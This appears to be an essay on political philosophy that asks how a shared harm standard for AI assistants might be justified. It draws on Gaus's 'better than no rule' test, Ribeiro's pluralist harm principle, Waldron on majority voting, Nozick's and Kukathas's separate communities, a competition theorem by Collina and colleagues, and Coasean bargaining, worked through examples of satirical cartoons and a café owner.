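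Quong claims to justify liberalism only to people he counts as reasonable, who already accept freedom, equality and fair cooperation. That seems defensible, since a rule acceptable to someone who denied other people's equality would probably be a bad one. But it means that a harm limit based on public justification still imposes values on the theocrat. Public justification also doesn't show whether Ana or the café owner is right, since both argue from fairness.

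### Better than no rule

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus proposed a test for narrowing the choice in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). Each person compares a proposed rule with having no rule on the subject, in which case nobody could make moral demands on anyone else about it. The rule has authority only if everyone has reason, given their own values, to prefer it to no rule.

Suppose Ana and a believer rank some rules about mocking religion online.

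| | Ana | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Allow it anywhere | Ban it |
| Second | Allow it after a warning | Allow it only on pages people choose to follow |
| Third | Allow it only on pages people choose to follow | Allow it after a warning |
| Fourth | No rule | No rule |
| Worst | Ban it | Allow it anywhere |

The believer ranks "allow it anywhere" below "no rule" because the first would oblige her to leave Ana alone and the second would not. Once we remove everything that either of them ranks below having no rule, only the two compromises remain. Each person can veto only the rules they consider worse for them than no rule, so this veto is much weaker than the veto over individual outputs.

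Gaus expected a society to settle on one of the remaining options gradually, as it does with other conventions, without needing a vote. Once most people follow that rule, everyone has a reason to keep to it, since they all prefer it to having no rule. He also thought that rights such as privacy and property help people live with disagreement, because each person can follow their own values within their own sphere and society has fewer joint decisions to make.

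The difficulty is that the result depends heavily on what happens without a rule. If assistants would write whatever their users asked, Ana would do well without a rule about advertising and could reject most restrictions. The other café owner would do badly and would have to accept nearly any rule that left him slightly better off than having none. Gaus accepted a similar consequence for the state, arguing that public justification favours a fairly small government. If assistants refused anything that affected other people until there was a rule, the other café owner would have the advantage. Someone has to choose this baseline, as with definitions of harm that compare a person's position with another possible position.

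The set of acceptable rules might also be empty, for example if some believers preferred having no rule to any rule that allowed mockery. Gaus would reply that the test depends on what people have reason to accept after careful thought, not on how stubborn they are, and that people are much worse off without shared rules. This reply is convincing for violence and property but less so for cartoons, because a town can manage without an agreed rule about them, so people lose much less by refusing to compromise.

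### Several grounds for the harm principle

Ribeiro (2017), in *A Pluralist Case for the Harm Principle*, defends Mill's principle on several grounds rather than a single theory. He first rejects the argument that the state should stay neutral between ways of life, since neutrality needs defending as much as the harm principle does. He thinks equal respect for citizens partly justifies the principle, but protects only ways of life that someone could reasonably defend, which leaves out many harmless choices that are merely thoughtless. He therefore adds four more grounds.

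- **Moral worth:** Good conduct has moral value only when people choose it because it is right, so forcing them to be good is pointless.
- **Self-government:** A democracy trusts ordinary people to choose its laws, so it can't consistently treat them as unfit to run their own lives.
- **Experiment:** People learn which ways of living are good by trying them and by watching others try, including those who choose badly.
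- **Individuality:** What is good for one person may not be good for another.

This breadth helps the principle win support. A devout believer with no interest in experiments in living might still agree that forced worship is worthless. Ribeiro also makes the principle more modest. It excludes two reasons for a law, that the conduct is immoral and that it is bad for the person who does it, but it doesn't put any type of conduct entirely beyond the law.

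Ribeiro argues that defining harm by rights is circular. Like Waldron, he would choose the definition that best serves the reasons for having the harm principle. But he gives five such reasons, and they may not all favour the same definition. If we value experiment, we have reason to welcome a cartoon that makes believers think again, but if we value equal respect, we may object to one that treats them with contempt. The argument from moral worth does not help us decide what counts as harm to others. People who accept the principle for different reasons could therefore disagree about its limits.

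### Letting a vote decide

The argument from self-government also explains when people need to vote. Ribeiro, citing Waldron, holds that majority rule is necessary because people can't each follow their own opinion about acts that affect others. When an act affects only the person who does it, people don't need to decide jointly. On this view, a vote is appropriate for exactly the cases that the harm limit covers.

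Waldron thought a fair vote respects people who disagree, because it gives each of them an equal say without treating the losers as unreasonable. He also pointed out that judges vote. When an appeal court splits, the majority wins, as when two judges outvoted one in the *Mogul* case. Leaving rights to a court therefore still means aggregating opinions, but only those of a few judges.

Gabriel adds that voting can make principles binding in a way that good arguments alone can't, because people have actually endorsed them. But he doesn't settle whether individuals or states should vote, and he notes that the paradoxes of social choice may return. Bao and colleagues likewise accept that a shared safety policy can't preserve every disagreement indefinitely. They think its legitimacy depends partly on whether the affected communities have a say in how to aggregate disagreement and when a binding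 rule is justified.

A majority could abuse the power to define harm by deciding that a minority's private worship harms its neighbours. The argument from self-government relies on a prior distinction between private acts and those that affect others. Waldron would let people vote on that distinction too, but he later made clear that he was assuming a society in which most people take individual and minority rights seriously. That may be a fair assumption about some countries. Voting on a harm limit for a global AI company raises a further problem, because no existing electorate includes all its users and everyone their outputs reach.

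### Communities with their own rules

Some liberals would avoid the need for a single electorate by letting people live under different rules. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick doubted that any one kind of life would be best for Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and Gandhi. He proposed a framework in which people may found communities, join any that will accept them, and leave. A community could impose much stricter rules than the state may, because its members have chosen to belong.

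The political theorist Chandran Kukathas went further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictured a free society as a group of islands, each a community with its own authority, held together by mutual toleration rather than a shared idea of justice. A community need not be liberal as long as its members are free to leave. Critics reply that this freedom is of little use to children, or to adults with no money or friends elsewhere.

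In an AI version, each community could write the rules for its own assistants. That alone wouldn't protect outsiders, but assistants could follow the rules of the place where an output arrives. Ana's assistant would then refuse to post the cartoon in a believers' forum but agree to post it on a satire site. Each group would get the rule it wanted without having to persuade the other. For offence online, this seems better than one definition of harm for everybody.

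The separate-communities reply works less well when an effect doesn't fall within any one community. The other café owner loses customers on a street that he and Ana share, and her brother reads the letter at home. The neighbours all have to live with the same result of the vote, because they can't close the street for some people and open it for others.

Nozick saw part of this problem. He observed that people in a large nation may know that others live differently without having to meet them, whereas people in a small community can't avoid meeting them. Social media makes a large nation more like a small community in this respect. He also gave everyone rights against force, theft and fraud, which the framework would enforce within and between communities. His proposal therefore includes a small common standard, with strong property rights that egalitarians would reject.

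Kukathas wanted to rely on toleration instead of a shared theory of justice. But when Ana and the believers each say the other should be more tolerant, they need some way to decide whether she should hold back or the believers should put up with the cartoon.

### Competing AI providers

Competition between companies might achieve some of what separate communities promise, because users can switch. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove a result about this in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. In their model, each company first commits to how its AI will talk to people, and each user then chooses a company, has a conversation and acts on it. The companies have their own aims, such as selling a drug, and none of them needs to share any user's aims.

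The theorem depends on two conditions. Each company's preferences must be roughly a sum of separate preferences about what each user does, and each user's own preferences must be roughly a weighted mix of what various companies want that user to do. If the companies can personalize, then in every equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no company gains by changing its behaviour alone,

user's expected benefit ≥ *B* − 2*a* − 2*bμ*

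*B* is what the user would get from a perfectly loyal AI that had only the information these companies share. The errors *a* and *b* measure how far the user's and the companies' preferences depart from the two conditions. The factor *μ* is larger when the companies whose aims match those of the user care little about that user. If both conditions hold exactly, the user gets at least *B*.

To prove this, suppose a user were doing worse. Any of these companies could then offer the perfectly loyal service to that user alone, and the user would switch to it. In equilibrium, no company gains by doing so. Because the user's benefit is a mix of the companies' benefits, the user can't gain much from the offer either, which contradicts the assumption that the user was doing badly.

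The guarantee can fail without personalization, as in this example from the paper, with some numbers filled in. Two companies know which of 20 options is right, and two users don't. A user gets 1 for choosing correctly, 0.1 for doing nothing and 0 for a wrong choice, so doing nothing is better than guessing, which gives 0.05 on average. The first company gets ⅓ if the first user chooses correctly and ⅔ if the second user does nothing. The second company's preferences are the reverse.

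If both companies must treat all users alike, each company gets ⅔ when both stay silent. A company that revealed the answer would inform both users and get only ⅓, so both stay silent and each user gets 0.1. With personalization, the first company can tell the first user the answer and the second company can tell the second user, so each user gets 1.

Collina and colleagues also prove that the guarantee in the personalized market still holds when a new user with unusual preferences arrives. They tested their conditions on survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as companies, and found that a weighted mix of models matched each group's opinions fairly well. The models weren't competing, so the result supports the paper's assumptions more than its prediction.

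The theorem doesn't cover harm to third parties. In the model, each user's benefit depends only on their own action and the facts, so it leaves out what the café owner loses when Ana acts on her assistant's advice. If Ana wants to post fake reviews and one company is happy for her to do so, competition helps her get them.

Companies may have reasons to care about outsiders, since the café owner might be a customer too, and the model allows a company to dislike what Ana does. But one competitor willing to help her is enough to make that company's restraint ineffective, so the owner's protection depends on a rule that binds all the companies. The theorem supports personalization for advice that affects only the user, but it does not remove the need for a common standard for advice that affects others.

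### Paying for permission

People who can't agree on a rule might still agree on a price. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the British economist Ronald Coase argued that stopping one person from harming another also harms the person who is stopped. One of his examples was *Sturges v Bridgman*, an English case from 1879. A confectioner had used noisy machinery for many years before a doctor built a consulting room next to it and sued. The court ruled for the doctor. Coase pointed out that there would have been no conflict without the doctor's new room, so both of them had caused the problem.

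He then argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two would reach the most valuable arrangement regardless of which one had the legal right. Suppose Ana hangs her cartoon in the café window, opposite a small place of worship. The cartoon brings her £300 in extra sales, and the congregation values its absence at £500.

| Who has the right | What they agree | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | She takes the cartoon down | The congregation pays her between £300 and £500 |
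| The congregation | The cartoon stays down, because she won't pay the £500 they would need | Nobody |

The cartoon is taken down in both cases. Nobody has to decide whether it is harmful, because the parties only need a clear right to bargain from, and a coin toss could determine who holds it. The resulting standard would bind everyone without expressing anyone's view of religion or insult.

But the congregation is worse off in the first case, where it loses at least £300. Many believers would see paying someone to stop mocking their god as a second insult. Ana would also have a reason to threaten more cartoons to collect more money, and with an assistant she could make a new one in seconds. Deciding who starts with the right therefore means deciding who deserves to pay, as with Lewd and Prude's book.

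Who holds the initial right can also change the arrangement itself. Suppose the congregation is poor and can raise only £200, but wouldn't give permission for less than £5,000. If Ana has the right, the cartoon stays up, because £200 is less than the £300 she would lose. If the congregation has the right, the cartoon never goes up, because Ana won't pay £5,000. People often demand far more to give up something sacred than they could pay to protect it, so in disputes like this one the initial right may well decide the outcome.

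Bargaining is also expensive when many people are involved. Suppose Ana posts the cartoon online, where 50,000 people would each pay 2 pence to remove it. Their combined £1,000 is more than the £300 it is worth to her. But if taking part costs each of them 10 pence in time and trouble, the bargain costs £5,000 and never happens. Each person can also hope that the others will pay. Coase knew that real bargaining is costly, and he concluded that the law's choice of who has the right then matters a great deal. He wanted courts to compare the overall results of each choice, which again requires valuing a believer's distress against Ana's sales.

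Personal AI assistants might lower these costs by negotiating for their users, perhaps with thousands of strangers at once. That would help with the 10 pence, but people would still have reason to exaggerate how much they minded or to leave payment to others. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the problem of exaggeration can't be fully solved even for one buyer and one seller. If each knows only their own valuation and either valuation might be the higher, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without outside subsidy.
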